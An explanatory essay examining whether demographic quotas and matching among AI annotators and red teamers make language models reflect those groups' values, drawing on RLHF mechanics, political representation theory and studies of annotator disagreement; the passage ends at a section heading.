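# Does demographic representation among AI annotators produce representation of their values?

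## What annotators do and what a quota is meant to change

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting the next word across very large collections of text. This training makes them fluent, but also liable to reproduce the insults and bad advice in that text. Developers therefore train them further. As part of this work, they pay people, called annotators, to rate, label or compare the models' answers, and use these judgements to adjust the models or test them for harm.

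Annotators do not all make the same judgments, so it may matter who they are. Some developers and researchers set quotas for how many annotators must come from each demographic group. Others send material about a group to members of that group. In both cases, they hope the model will end up closer to the annotators' values.

This hope joins what political theorists call descriptive and substantive representation. The terms come from Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Representation* summarises. In descriptive representation, the representative shares the characteristics or experiences of the people represented, and the test is how accurate the likeness is. Substantive representation concerns what the representative does, and the test is whether the outcomes serve the interests of the people represented.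 Some theorists identify those interests with the preferences people express, while others define them by an objective standard. A pool of annotators that mirrors the census has descriptive representation as soon as the developer recruits it, but whether it also has substantive representation depends on how the model later behaves.

### One question, from prompt to model

In a hypothetical case, a parent tells a chatbot that their baby is deaf and asks whether to go ahead with a cochlear implant, a surgically fitted device that sends sound signals to the hearing nerve. The model writes two answers. Answer A recommends surgery as early as possible and mentions sign language as a fallback. Answer B gives the implant and sign language equal space and suggests meeting some deaf adults before deciding. Neither contains a factual mistake. They differ partly in whether they present deafness as a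 defect to correct or as a way of life with its own language, and deaf people themselves disagree about which view is right.

Three annotators read the pair and say which answer is better. Developers ask for a comparison because, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The annotators usually mark their choice on a scale, such as five points from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties, but their developers still reduced each mark to a binary signal of which answer won before training.

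The winning answer was only judged better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be poor. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of attempts to make models reflect human disagreement, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out that this limits what recruitment can achieve, because people cannot choose a view that nobody put in front of them. A deaf annotator who thinks both A and B miss the point cannot record that by choosing between them, however carefully the developer recruited her.

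Suppose two annotators choose A and one chooses B. The developer must combine the three judgements into one training signal, a step called aggregation. A majority vote selects A and discards the judgement for B, though other rules would give it some weight.

Next comes the tuning itself. In the standard recipe, which Coyne (2026) sets out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the developer uses the combined judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns a score to any answer. The developer then adjusts the language model, by trial and reward, so that it becomes more likely to write answers that score well. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Preference fine-tuning is the broader name for any method that adjusts a trained model towards the outputs annotators rated higher, and a popular newer version, direct preference optimization, does without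 the reward model. It works straight from the pairs, by making the following quantity as small as possible for each one. The notation is close to that of Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*:

loss = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) − c ] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected answer, and π the probability that the model writes a given answer to that prompt. The term c is the same difference between the two log-probabilities in a reference model, normally the model before tuning. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a setting that the developer chooses. At the start the bracket is zero, σ gives one half, and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as training makes y⁺ more probable relative to y⁻ than it was at the start. When β times the bracket reaches 2, the loss is about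 0.13, and more training on this pair can reduce it only slightly.

The formula includes the prompt and both answers but not the annotator. The annotators' identity can therefore affect the model only through which answer wins and how much weight the developer gives each comparison. If deaf and hearing annotators would have chosen A at the same rate, swapping one for the other changes nothing in training. Even if they would have chosen differently, a single comparison has only a tiny effect, and the model changes as many of them accumulate. It also generalises from them, so judgements about implants may alter its advice on hearing aids, or its tone with worried parents, in ways that no annotator saw or approved.

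A quota also settles only part of what the developer must decide. Coyne lists four groups of decisions: whom to select, what to instruct them, how to check their work and how to aggregate it. Annotators will judge differently if asked which answer best fits company policy than if asked what the system should be unable to say. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that annotators in five countries were told to follow their own opinion when creating its dataset. Projects of this kind often have annotators apply an external rubric instead.

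Screening annotators for agreement with researchers can undo the effect of a demographic quota. In 2022, the OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Coyne says they screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75 per cent. A pool of annotators could pass a screen like that and still meet any demographic quota, but its deaf members would tend to be deaf people who judge as the researchers do.

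Not all the judgements come from people any more, because developers also use AI models to compare answers. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. A rule about human annotators covers only the human data.

Red teamers write prompts meant to make a model produce harmful output, so that the developer can find the failure and fix it. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces the term to military planning and cybersecurity. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a red-teaming project at Google DeepMind, each red teamer received a rule from the company's safety policy, such as the one against hate speech, and sometimes a demographic group to target. They then tried to make the model break the rule in conversation. Two annotators read the transcript, rated on a four-point scale whether the model had broken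 the rule, and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read the reasons and added a rating.

A red teamer's background could affect which failures the team looks for, and an annotator's background could affect which results it counts as failures. A developer can recruit for either job or both.

### Pool quotas and demographic matching

A pool quota sets the share of the annotator pool that must come from a given group. Sana and colleagues write theirs as a lower and an upper bound on the number of people in each category. They wanted a panel resembling American adults on seven attributes, including age, religion and education, and they allowed each group's share to be up to a tenth larger or smaller than its share of the adult population. Their panel had 145 people, the most they could draw from an existing set of annotators without breaking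 a bound. In a panel that size, a group that makes up 13 per cent of adults would get between 17 and 20 places. The bounds apply to one attribute at a time, so a panel can have the right number of women and the right number of Muslims but no Muslim women.

Some projects use looser versions of a quota. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes a project that recruited people in the United States and Britain by demographic stratum, then adjusted the results to census figures so that under-recruited groups counted for more. It used their judgements to evaluate models. Quotas also don't have to match census shares. Coyne distinguishes a representative pool, whose make-up roughly tracks the population, from a diverse one, which contains a wide range of relevant differences. For a diverse pool to include more than one or two members of a small group, that group might need far more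 than its proportional share.

In demographic matching, the developer assigns each item about a group to annotators or red teamers who belong to that group (the in-group) and not to anyone else (the out-group). Weidinger and colleagues matched annotators to the group each attack targeted, but also collected some deliberately mismatched ratings for comparison. They assigned half of the red-teaming attacks on a group to its members and half to the out-group.

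The two rules can produce very different data from the same people. Suppose a project has 100 annotators, ten of them deaf, and 1,000 items to judge, forty of which concern deafness. Each item goes to three annotators. If the project has only a pool quota and assigns items at random, deaf annotators make about 300 of the 3,000 judgements, but only about twelve of those are on the items about deafness. About eleven of the forty items will go to at least one deaf annotator, and about one will go to two or more. The implant question would most likely go to three hearing people. With matching, deaf annotators make all 120 judgements on the forty items and need not see any of the other 960. A developer has reason to want the quota if they think deaf people's values bear on all of the model's output, and matching if they think deaf people are the best judges of harm to deaf people, and a project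 can do both.

A quota sets each group's share of the annotators, but unless the developer corrects for it, a group's influence on training depends on how many comparisons its members complete. If the ten deaf annotators each complete 20 comparisons and the ninety hearing ones each complete 200, a tenth of the pool supplies about 1 per cent of the data. Sana and colleagues guard against this by averaging each person's comparisons first and then averaging across people, so that a prolific annotator has no more weight than a slow one.

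### Different labels, different outputs, better fit

Three separate outcomes could follow from recruiting a group, and people who write about the subject often run them together.

Two groups of annotators may label the same material differently. To find out, researchers need both groups to judge the same material, since otherwise a gap between their labels may only reflect differences in what they read. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had all 1,095 participants, from the United States and Germany, rate answers from one shared set.

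Differences between groups' labels may lead to differences in the model's outputs, but the labels alone cannot establish this. Majority voting may remove a difference, a group may supply too few comparisons to affect the model, or a later stage of training may override the effect. Testing for it requires training models on the different labels and comparing their outputs. Ali and colleagues trained a separate model on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings on the two sides of each contrast so that the amount of data could not explain the result.

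The outputs may fit the group's values better. People usually mean this outcome when they say that a quota gives a group a voice in AI. Unlike the other two outcomes, it requires a measurement of the group's values that doesn't come from the training labels. As Wu and Bodhwani write, "movement is not fidelity". They are discussing models instructed to answer from a particular group's perspective, but their proposed test also applies to models that learned from a group's labels. It takes the distance between the model's answers and the group's answers before the change and subtracts the distance afterwards. A positive result means that the model moved towards the group. Evidence of a change in the outputs alone does not show whether they moved towards the group or away from it.

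Suppose 70 per cent of deaf people in a survey choose answer B to the question about the implant, and the untuned model gives B half the time. The developer tunes the model on the majority votes of deaf annotators, and it then gives B every time. The model has moved toward the answer most deaf people prefer, but the gap between how often it gives B and how often the group chooses B has grown from 20 points to 30. The model got worse if the aim is to reproduce the spread of views among deaf people, but better if the aim is to give the answer most of them prefer. A developer has to choose between these aims before measuring fit.

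It also has to specify whose values it is measuring. Sana and colleagues compare their models with a constitution, a written list of principles for how a model should behave. Its 75 clauses came from a separate project with a representative American panel. That makes it suitable outside evidence for a claim about the American public, but it would not settle a claim about deaf Americans, because a model can suit a population as a whole and misjudge every group within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, four-fifths of one group and one-fifth of another group of equal size prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the even split overall, but is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group.

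Evidence for one of these outcomes is therefore not evidence for the next. Deaf and hearing annotators may label the implant question differently without changing how a model trained on their labels answers it. Even if the model's answer does change, deaf people may still not find their own values in it.

### Why India's reserved seats bear on the question

Outside AI, researchers have studied for decades whether changing who holds a position changes the results, and India offers some of the clearest cases. The country reserves certain elected offices for women, for Scheduled Castes (the official category for historically excluded castes, or Dalits) and for Scheduled Tribes (the category for indigenous communities). Only members of the named group may stand for a reserved seat, but voters of every group take part in the election. The rule guarantees descriptive representation but does not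 determine what the office-holder does, which researchers can measure through decisions such as how a village council spends its money. Where officials choose the reserved seats by lottery, reserved and unreserved places are alike on average beforehand, so the rule probably caused any later difference in decisions. However, the head of a village council holds a public office with its own powers, whereas an annotator contributes one judgement among thousands to a process that the developer designs and can overrule. The Indian evidence therefore cannot be used to estimate how much an annotator quota will change a model, but it is relevant to the assumption behind the quota, that a rule about who makes decisions will affect those decisions.

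## Why shared identity might or might not carry shared values

Hanna Pitkin, who distinguished descriptive from substantive representation, doubted that resemblance achieves much by itself. She defined "to represent" as to "make present again" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Descriptive representation is a form of standing for someone, as a portrait stands for its sitter. Substantive representation is acting for someone, as a lawyer acts for a client. A lawyer doesn't need to resemble the client to do this, and resemblance alone wouldn't be enough.

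Even a likeness involves choices about what to show. Thomas Fossen points out in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* (2019) that a picture shows its subject as something. Pitkin had noticed this, but the phrase "standing for" leaves it out. A developer who sets annotator quotas for age and religion portrays the public as people of certain ages and religions, and would portray the same public differently by setting quotas for income and disability.

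Pitkin's main complaint was that descriptive representation considers only what representatives are like and leaves out the activity of governing. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, quotes Pitkin as finding "no room" in it for "leadership, initiative or creative action". Mansbridge disagrees. She had studied New England town meetings, where ordinary residents make the decisions, and thought a random sample of Americans could show as much initiative as those residents. She accepts that a national legislature chosen at random would lose some talent. For annotation that loss is probably small, since choosing between two answers takes less skill than drafting a law.

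According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pitkin's concept of formalistic representation covers how representatives get their position (authorisation) and how they answer for what they do in it (accountability). A deaf annotator whom a developer recruits under a quota has neither tie to deaf people, who did not choose her and can't dismiss her. She represents them, if at all, only by resembling them, and Pitkin thought resemblance was not enough.

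### The case for presence

In *The Politics of Presence* (1998, first published in 1995), Anne Phillips argues that political representation should take account of who the representatives are as well as which policies they support. She contrasts this with the "politics of ideas", in which voters judge representatives by their declared policies and it hardly matters who speaks for a policy, so a man can promise childcare as well as a woman can. She gives four reasons for her position. The membership of an assembly shows who counts as a full member of society. People argue harder for their own concerns than for other people's. Parties offer policies in packages, so a voter who picks a party for its tax policy has no say on a matter the party never mentioned. Finally, some options stay off the agenda until the people who need them help to write it.

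The last two reasons show how much an annotator's role differs from a legislator's, because an annotator can only choose between the answers on her screen. A red teamer writes her own prompts, so her role is closer to what Phillips had in mind.

Mansbridge asked "Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?" and answered with a "contingent yes". She distinguishes deliberation, in which legislators try to work out which policies are good and for whom, from aggregation, in which they count votes to settle a conflict that discussion hasn't removed. For example, a committee discussing the design of surgical instruments should include somebody who knows what it is like to use them left-handed. But a right-handed member has enough incentive to vote in left-handers' interests if ignoring them would lose her the next election. Likeness between legislators and the people they represent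 therefore matters much more for deliberation than for aggregation.

Annotators usually work alone and the developer counts their answers, so their work is more like voting than deliberating. Mansbridge thinks representatives can vote well for people unlike them, but only because those people can threaten to remove them from office. Deaf people can't make that threat against an annotator, so they depend on what the annotator happens to think. Mansbridge's reason for doing without likeness in a vote therefore doesn't count against annotator quotas.

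She names four conditions in which a disadvantaged group has good reason to want representatives of its own.

Shared identity can improve representation where groups mistrust each other. Where one group has long dominated another, people may not speak frankly to a representative from the dominant group. Mansbridge cites Claudine Gay's finding that African Americans were more likely to contact their legislator if the legislator was also African American. Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study for women and found no such effect, so the benefit seems to depend on how deep the mistrust is. Annotators have no constituents who could confide in them. A developer would gain more from shared identity by having deaf interviewers ask deaf people about its model than by only collecting ratings.

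Interests may also be uncrystallised, when an issue is too new or too neglected for parties and candidates to have taken positions on it. In 1993 Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black member of the US Senate, objected to a measure renewing a patent on a design that included the Confederate flag, and changed enough colleagues' minds to defeat it. She had almost certainly never mentioned the issue in her campaign, and no voter would have punished her for missing it. Mansbridge thinks Moseley-Braun noticed it because of her experience as a Black American, which many of her voters shared. This condition carries over to AI better than the others do, because people ask chatbots about things that no party has a policy on and that the developer's rule-writers never foresaw. But Moseley-Braun raised an issue nobody had asked her about. Red teamers can do that, and annotators who rate whatever comes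 up on the screen mostly can't.

The remaining conditions concern benefits that don't depend on what the representative does. Where the law once barred a group from voting, the absence of its members from office suggests that they are unfit to rule, and their presence there changes that impression. Mansbridge cares more about how this affects the powerful than about providing role models for the group. And where a group regards the political system as illegitimate, its members may accept decisions more readily, even ones they dislike, if they can see people like themselves taking part. Both benefits depend on people knowing who the representatives are, and nobody watches annotators work. A quota for deaf annotators therefore won't change anyone's view of whether deaf people can govern, and it will increase deaf people's trust in a model only if they know about the quota.

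Mansbridge favours roughly proportional representation in practice, although in theory a debate needs only one person to raise a group's point. A lone member may not dare to speak, may fail to convince the others that her view is widespread, and can't sit on every committee. Above all, one person can't convey the disagreements within a group. The argument for numbers is stronger for annotators, because a lone annotator can't persuade the others as a legislator can, and is outvoted.

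She also sees several drawbacks. Institutions that encourage people to think of themselves as members of subgroups can weaken their ties to the whole. Voters may trust a representative who resembles them and stop checking what that person does. In *Should Workers Represent Workers?* (2015) she adds that attention to legislators' backgrounds can distract from their capacity and their willingness to promote good policies. She therefore prefers arrangements that are easy to change, such as a party's own list of candidates, to quotas in a constitution. A prejudiced audience may also believe a representative less because she belongs to the group, according to the description of philosopher Wendy Salkin's work by Stanford's Clayman Institute for Gender Research. Annotation can avoid this last problem if the developer counts the labels without looking at who gave them.

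### Which members of the group?

Mansbridge worries most about essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share a nature that nobody outside it has. The claim that only women can represent women implies that any woman can represent all women and that no woman can represent men. To show how this hides differences among women, she describes a 16-member official commission on women's status in Illinois, which discussed a bill that would make a man accused of rape prove that the woman had consented. Black women had particular reasons to hesitate, including the history of lynching and racism in the police. One member of the commission was a Black woman, and Mansbridge can't tell how much the others considered these reasons, if at all.

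Her reply to the objection is that the case for descriptive representation doesn't have to assume a shared nature. It can rest on a history of exclusion, and it lapses when the barriers are gone. One could also defend a quota on statistical grounds, which requires only that members of the group be more likely than outsiders to hold the view in question. That seems right, but whether they are more likely to hold it is an empirical question. A tendency in a group of millions may be too weak to show up in the twenty people a developer recruits, and it doesn't guarantee that any one of them holds the view.

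In *Preferable descriptive representatives* (2002), Suzanne Dovi argues that the best representatives of a disadvantaged group have strong mutual relationships with its dispossessed subgroups. For deaf people, that might mean someone who is in regular contact with deaf people who have little schooling or no work, and whom they would regard as an ally. Asking applicants only whether they are deaf can't identify such a person. Some theorists thought that nobody could or should set criteria for choosing among a group's members, because doing so might seem to concede that group members aren't needed. Mansbridge (2023), returning to her own argument, agrees with Dovi that some representatives are preferable to others and adds that which ones are preferable will vary with the context.

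The usual ways of recruiting may even favour unrepresentative members of a group. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò describes a journalist who offered him a story because he is Black and she is not. He had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. His Nigerian-American family had benefited from immigration rules that favoured skilled workers, and he was a professor. Much of what made his life different from the lives of people in such neighbourhoods had also put him in a position to get the offer. Táíwò calls the general problem elite capture, in which a group's best-off members control its agenda and resources. Members of excluded groups must pass through a long series of filters to reach the "rooms" where powerful people make decisions, so the ones who get in are likely to be unusual.

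Annotators need a computer, spare hours and enough fluency in the language to compare two long answers. Táíwò notes that 44 per cent of the world's population had no internet access. A demographic quota can only select from the people who meet these requirements.

He concedes that listening to the group member in the room is often better than what people did before, and may be the best they can do if access to the room stays the same, but he would rather change who gets in. When the tap water in Flint, Michigan, turned foul in 2014, residents needed laboratories, not deference to their experience, and they got them by recruiting scientists and distributing sampling kits to their neighbours. The equivalent for AI would be an organisation of deaf people that designs its own test of a model, with technical help, instead of supplying raters for the developer's test.

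Epistemologists disagree about how much others should defer to people because they belong to a marginalised group. In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, Tilton and Toole accept that marginalised people are often better placed to recognise their own oppression. But they hold that real understanding of it comes from working it out with others in a similar position, not automatically from being in that position. They want institutions to include marginalised people without adopting their judgements wholesale. If they are right, a member of a deaf campaign group may have more insight to offer than a deaf person a platform picks at random, but may be less typical of deaf people.

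*Why You Ought to Defer*, by Pearlman and Williams, argues that when members of a marginalised group describe their own experience of marginalisation, outsiders have a duty to defer unless something outweighs it, because the speakers know relevant facts that outsiders lack. The duty is to believe the speaker and to act on what she says, and outsiders may still have a duty to act without believing her. In the paper's example, a non-binary person asks a restaurant owner to take down a toilet sign that shows a mermaid or an alien for "all genders". The owner may have reason to remove it without being convinced. A developer could likewise act on an annotator's label that it finds puzzling. The argument supports matching annotators to questions about their own group's marginalisation much better than it supports demographic quotas for the whole pool. It covers deaf people's testimony about how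 others treat deaf people, for example, but gives them no special standing on recipes or tax.

### When the office-holder's own wishes count

A recruit who shares the group's values may still not act on them if something compels her to do otherwise. Two economic models of elections lead to opposite conclusions about this.

A hypothetical town has five voters and a fund of £100,000, part of which could pay for sign-language classes. The voters want to spend £0, £10,000, £40,000, £70,000 and £90,000 on the classes, and the two who want to spend the most are deaf. Each votes for the candidate who would spend closest to the amount they want.

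Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) models candidates who want to win and whose promises voters can rely on. Suppose the candidates are the citizens who want 10 and 70. If each promises what they want, each gets two votes, and the middle voter, who wants 40, is equally far from both. The second candidate can break the tie by promising 60. The first then wins the middle voter back with 30, the second replies with 45, and so on until both promise 40 and neither can gain by moving. Whoever wins therefore spends 40. If the office is reserved for deaf people but everyone can vote, as with India's reserved seats, two deaf candidates compete in the same way and both end up promising 40, so the town has a deaf office-holder but the same budget.

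Martin Osborne and Al Slivinski (1996), in *A Model of Political Competition with Citizen-Candidates*, and Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate (1997), in *An Economic Model of Representative Democracy*, dropped the assumption that promises bind. Their model has three steps:

1. Any citizen may stand for office, at some cost in money or effort.
2. Everyone votes. They ignore promises and go by what they know of each candidate's preferences.
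3. The winner does what she wanted to do all along.

If the citizens who want 10 and 70 stand, they tie, and a coin toss decides which amount the town spends. The middle voter, who wants 40, doesn't stand because she would get one vote to their two each. Provided that standing isn't too expensive, neither candidate will withdraw, because the other would then win outright. If the office is again reserved for deaf people, the citizen who wants 70 stands unopposed, because she would beat the one who wants 90 by four votes to one. Average spending then rises from 40 to 70. The model also allows an outcome in which the middle voter stands alone and spends 40, and the reservation raises spending to 70 in that case too.

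The hearing voters still influenced the result, since their votes would keep out the candidate who wanted 90. When everyone can vote, they will tend to choose the member of the group whose wishes they mind least. If one of the deaf citizens had wanted 40, she would have won, and the reservation would have made no difference.

Actual politicians fall somewhere between the two models. Parties discipline them and voters can remove them, but not over every decision. Mansbridge calls it "introspective representation" when legislators vote for what they themselves think is right. In 1981 a rural legislator in Illinois told her that he knew his constituents' view of the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee for women, because they had grown up and worked the way he had. Voters can influence such a legislator only when they choose him.

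Annotators never face an election, so neither model describes them exactly. If the developer tells an annotator to follow her own opinion and doesn't check her answers, she is like a citizen-candidate who has won and can act on her own views. If the developer instead compares her answers with its own and drops her when they differ too much, she does best by guessing what it wants, as Downs's candidates do best by guessing what the middle voter wants. The developer also decides who gets the job, and it may prefer the deaf applicants whose views it objects to least.

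### Three jobs an annotator can have

Coyne distinguishes three purposes for which developers use annotators' judgements, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. Developers often don't tell anyone, including the annotators, which purpose they have in mind. A quota can achieve something different for each purpose.

Under extension, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every answer themselves. An annotator who disagrees with the designers has made a mistake, and they can overrule her. Coyne considers worries about representation misplaced here, and would even expect the best annotators to resemble the designers. A quota could still help a little. If the designers have banned insults to deaf people, deaf annotators may recognise an insult that hearing ones miss. The model then follows the rule more accurately, but the rule still reflects the designers'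 values.

Annotators may also supply evidence about what a community thinks. The pool then works like an opinion poll, and it should resemble that community. For a small group, however, a proportional quota changes the estimate very little. Suppose a tenth of the public is deaf, and 70 per cent of deaf people and 40 per cent of hearing people prefer an answer that gives cochlear implants and sign language equal space. A pool with no deaf members would put public support at 40 per cent, and a proportional pool would put it at 43. To find out that most deaf people prefer that answer, the designers have to look at deaf people's labels separately.

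The evidence may instead concern a fact, such as whether an answer would harm a deaf reader. Coyne thinks that a wide range of annotators matters more here than proportions do, since people in a particular position may be the only ones who can foresee certain harms. He also mentions Condorcet's jury theorem. If people judge independently, adding voters makes a majority vote more reliable when each is more likely to be right than wrong, and less reliable when each is more likely to be wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that deaf annotators judge such harms correctly 70 per cent of the time and hearing annotators 40 per cent. A majority vote would be right about 78 per cent of the time with three deaf annotators and about 35 per cent with three hearing ones. With one deaf and two hearing annotators, it would be right about half the time, which is worse than asking the deaf annotator alone.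 On these assumptions, matching annotators to the affected group works well, and putting one member of that group in a hearing majority works badly. If hearing annotators were right 60 per cent of the time, adding them would reduce accuracy much less.

Under the authority model, annotators settle a question because they have the standing to do so, even if it has no correct answer. Coyne calls a pool of such annotators a "mini-legislature". He admits that a lone annotator has no authority over anyone, but a group might have some if it is a random or representative selection of the public and the developer agrees to follow its decisions. Critics could object that annotators can't be independent of a company that hires them and designs their task. Coyne answers that governments also set up agencies and then leave them to decide.

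An ordinary quota only partly meets these requirements. It can fill every category with volunteers from one platform, which gives the right proportions without a random draw. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues suggest in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that the people a system affects could instead elect the annotators, or delegate their right to give feedback to someone they trust. Deaf annotators chosen in either way would have the authorisation that Pitkin's formalistic representation requires.

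Authority is the only one of the three roles in which a quota can succeed without changing the model. Suppose a representative panel decides how a chatbot should discuss a disputed political question and chooses the policy the company had already drafted. The chatbot behaves as it would have anyway, but the public, through the panel, has made a decision that a few employees would otherwise have made, and people who dislike the policy have a better reason to put up with it. The panel adds this legitimacy only if the company would also have adopted the opposite decision.

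A diverse annotator pool may still make the model look more legitimate. Mansbridge's fourth condition concerns whether people in fact accept an institution, and they may accept one that only advertises its diversity. Coyne calls it misattribution when a developer describes its annotators as experts or representatives but makes the decisions itself. Some of the responsibility for harmful outputs then appears to shift from the developer to the annotators.

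A developer can use all three roles in one model if it keeps them separate. Coyne would have the designers choose the chatbot's tone, treat annotators as evidence on the correct dose of a drug, and give them authority over whether the chatbot should take a side in a political controversy. He rules out combining extension with authority on the same question, because annotators selected for agreeing with the developer lack the independence that authority requires. So even a well-designed quota will matter for only some of a model's answers.

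### What has to hold for a quota to change a model

For recruitment from a group to move a model towards that group's values, these theories jointly imply four conditions:

1. **The groups differ.** Deaf and hearing people would label at least some answers differently.
2. **The recruits share their group's view.** They may not, if the filters that worry Táíwò let in only unusual members, or if the people choosing among them prefer the most agreeable.
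3. **The recruits have discretion.** Neither a candidate who must promise what the middle voter wants nor an annotator who must guess what the designers want can act on her own values.
4. **The decision survives later steps.** Other legislators can amend a bill, and aggregation or later training can cancel out a label.

If any one of them fails, the effect disappears, and partial failures multiply. For example, deaf and hearing people differ by 30 percentage points on the implant question. If platform recruits differ from hearing annotators by only two-thirds as much as deaf people in general do, the gap shrinks to 20 points. If fixed rules settle half of the comparisons and recruits use their own judgement only on the rest, the average gap in the labels falls to 10 points. If the developer then averages all the labels and deaf annotators supply a tenth of them, recruiting them instead of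 more hearing annotators changes the training signal by 1 point. Under demographic matching, deaf annotators would supply all the labels on this question, and the change would be 10 points.

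## How much of a person's judgement their demographic group accounts for

Most research on whether groups judge differently, and whether individual members share their group's view, concerns offensive language. Researchers ask people how offensive or toxic social media comments are, then compare the ratings of men and women, or of Black and white Americans. Rating a comment is a different task from choosing between two chatbot answers about a cochlear implant. But one would expect background to affect judgements of offensiveness, so if groups barely differ on those, a developer has less reason to expect large differences on ordinary chatbot answers.

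### Differences between group averages

For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) built POPQUORN, a dataset with 1,484 annotators whose mix of sex, age and race matched the US population. In its offensiveness task, 262 of them rated 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). Each person rated 50 comments, and each comment got about nine ratings. Pei and Jurgens chose mainly borderline comments, where they expected background to have the most influence.

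They then estimated how much each characteristic changed the rating of the same comment. Black annotators rated comments 0.29 points higher than white annotators did, equivalent to rating about three comments in ten one point higher. People aged 60 to 64 rated comments 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did. Women rated them 0.02 points lower than men did, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

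Pei and Jurgens also compared each racial group's average ratings with the comments' existing scores from an earlier project. White annotators' averages correlated with those scores at 0.66 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators, and Pei and Jurgens inferred that the earlier annotators were probably white. That inference is weak because a sample that mirrors the population supplies about six white ratings per comment and one Black rating. An average of six ratings is much steadier than a single rating, so Black annotators' averages would have matched the old scores less well even if the two groups judged alike.

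The racial gap is also less certain than it looked. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reran the analysis and allowed for the fact that some people rate more harshly than others. Fifty ratings from one harsh person aren't fifty independent pieces of evidence about how people of that race rate. With this correction, the estimates hardly moved, but the uncertainty around them more than tripled. Black annotators still rated about 0.19 points higher than Asian annotators, but the data were now consistent with a true gap anywhere from −0.13 to 0.50. None of the group differences remained statistically significant. Despite its thousands of ratings, POPQUORN has too few annotators to establish whether Black and white Americans differ on this task.

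In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested whether people rate comments about their own group differently. They compared three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and people who were neither. All three pools rated the same comments for toxicity, insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. Many of the comments mentioned African Americans or LGBTQ people. The rater's own identity made a statistically significant difference to the identity-related judgements.

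A statistically significant difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be small. Goyal and colleagues, who worked at Google, may have reduced the difference they found by screening annotators for agreement with the researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Candidates had to give the researchers' answer to at least 75 per cent of the screening questions, and the contractor took the highest scorers. However, the researchers left out ambiguous examples about the two groups to avoid imposing an answer.

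*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the main source of data on conversations with a chatbot. The dataset includes 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each of the 104 Americans in the final pool rated every conversation on 16 safety questions, whereas most projects collect only three to five ratings per conversation. The researchers wanted equal numbers of raters in twelve groups, one for each combination of three generations and four racial categories, but they ended up with 49 raters from the youngest generation and 27 from the oldest.

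Aroyo and colleagues measured how much the members of each racial group agreed with one another. This matters for recruitment because a group whose members disagree has no single view for a recruit to represent. Latino raters agreed most on one measure. On two others, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. Each of the four main racial groups had only 21 to 25 members, so a few unusual people could change the ranking.

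*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) compared people across countries, whose judgements might differ more than those of people within the United States. The study recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight cultural regions, and each person rated the offensiveness of 40 of 4,554 English-language comments. Agreement was low even within regions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 between people in different regions. North Americans agreed with one another about 30 per cent more than they agreed with outsiders, while people in the region that includes China agreed with outsiders as much as with one another.

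Region makes a difference, but two people from the same region still agree only slightly more often than they would by chance. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) calculated that individual annotators in the D3CODE data disagreed with the majority rating 47 per cent of the time.

Davani and colleagues also gave everyone a questionnaire about moral values and sorted them into six clusters by their answers. If values drive these ratings, people with similar values should agree more than people who live in the same region. Agreement within one cluster was 0.18, higher than in any region, but members of another cluster agreed with outsiders more than with one another. So even a direct measure of someone's general moral values doesn't reliably predict how they will rate a comment.

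In *Who and What?*, Maurer and colleagues searched for such links on a larger scale. They tested up to 19 annotator traits alongside hundreds of text features in four datasets of harmful language, including POPQUORN and D3CODE. Their method pushes weak or uncertain effects towards zero and keeps only those that clearly differ from it. In POPQUORN and a hate-speech dataset, no annotator trait had a clear effect by itself. They split D3CODE's annotators at random into two halves and analysed each separately. The one trait with a clear effect by itself in both halves was "care", the importance a person attaches to protecting others from emotional and physical harm.

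Demographic quotas don't select for care, a moral attitude, so a developer would have to ask annotators about it. In the fourth dataset, the two traits consistently linked to ratings were whether the annotator minded seeing the comment and whether they wanted it removed. Asking about either is close to asking for the rating again. Maurer and colleagues describe their approach as conservative, and it could miss a small difference between men and women, though it is less likely to miss a large one.

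### What a small share of the variation can hide

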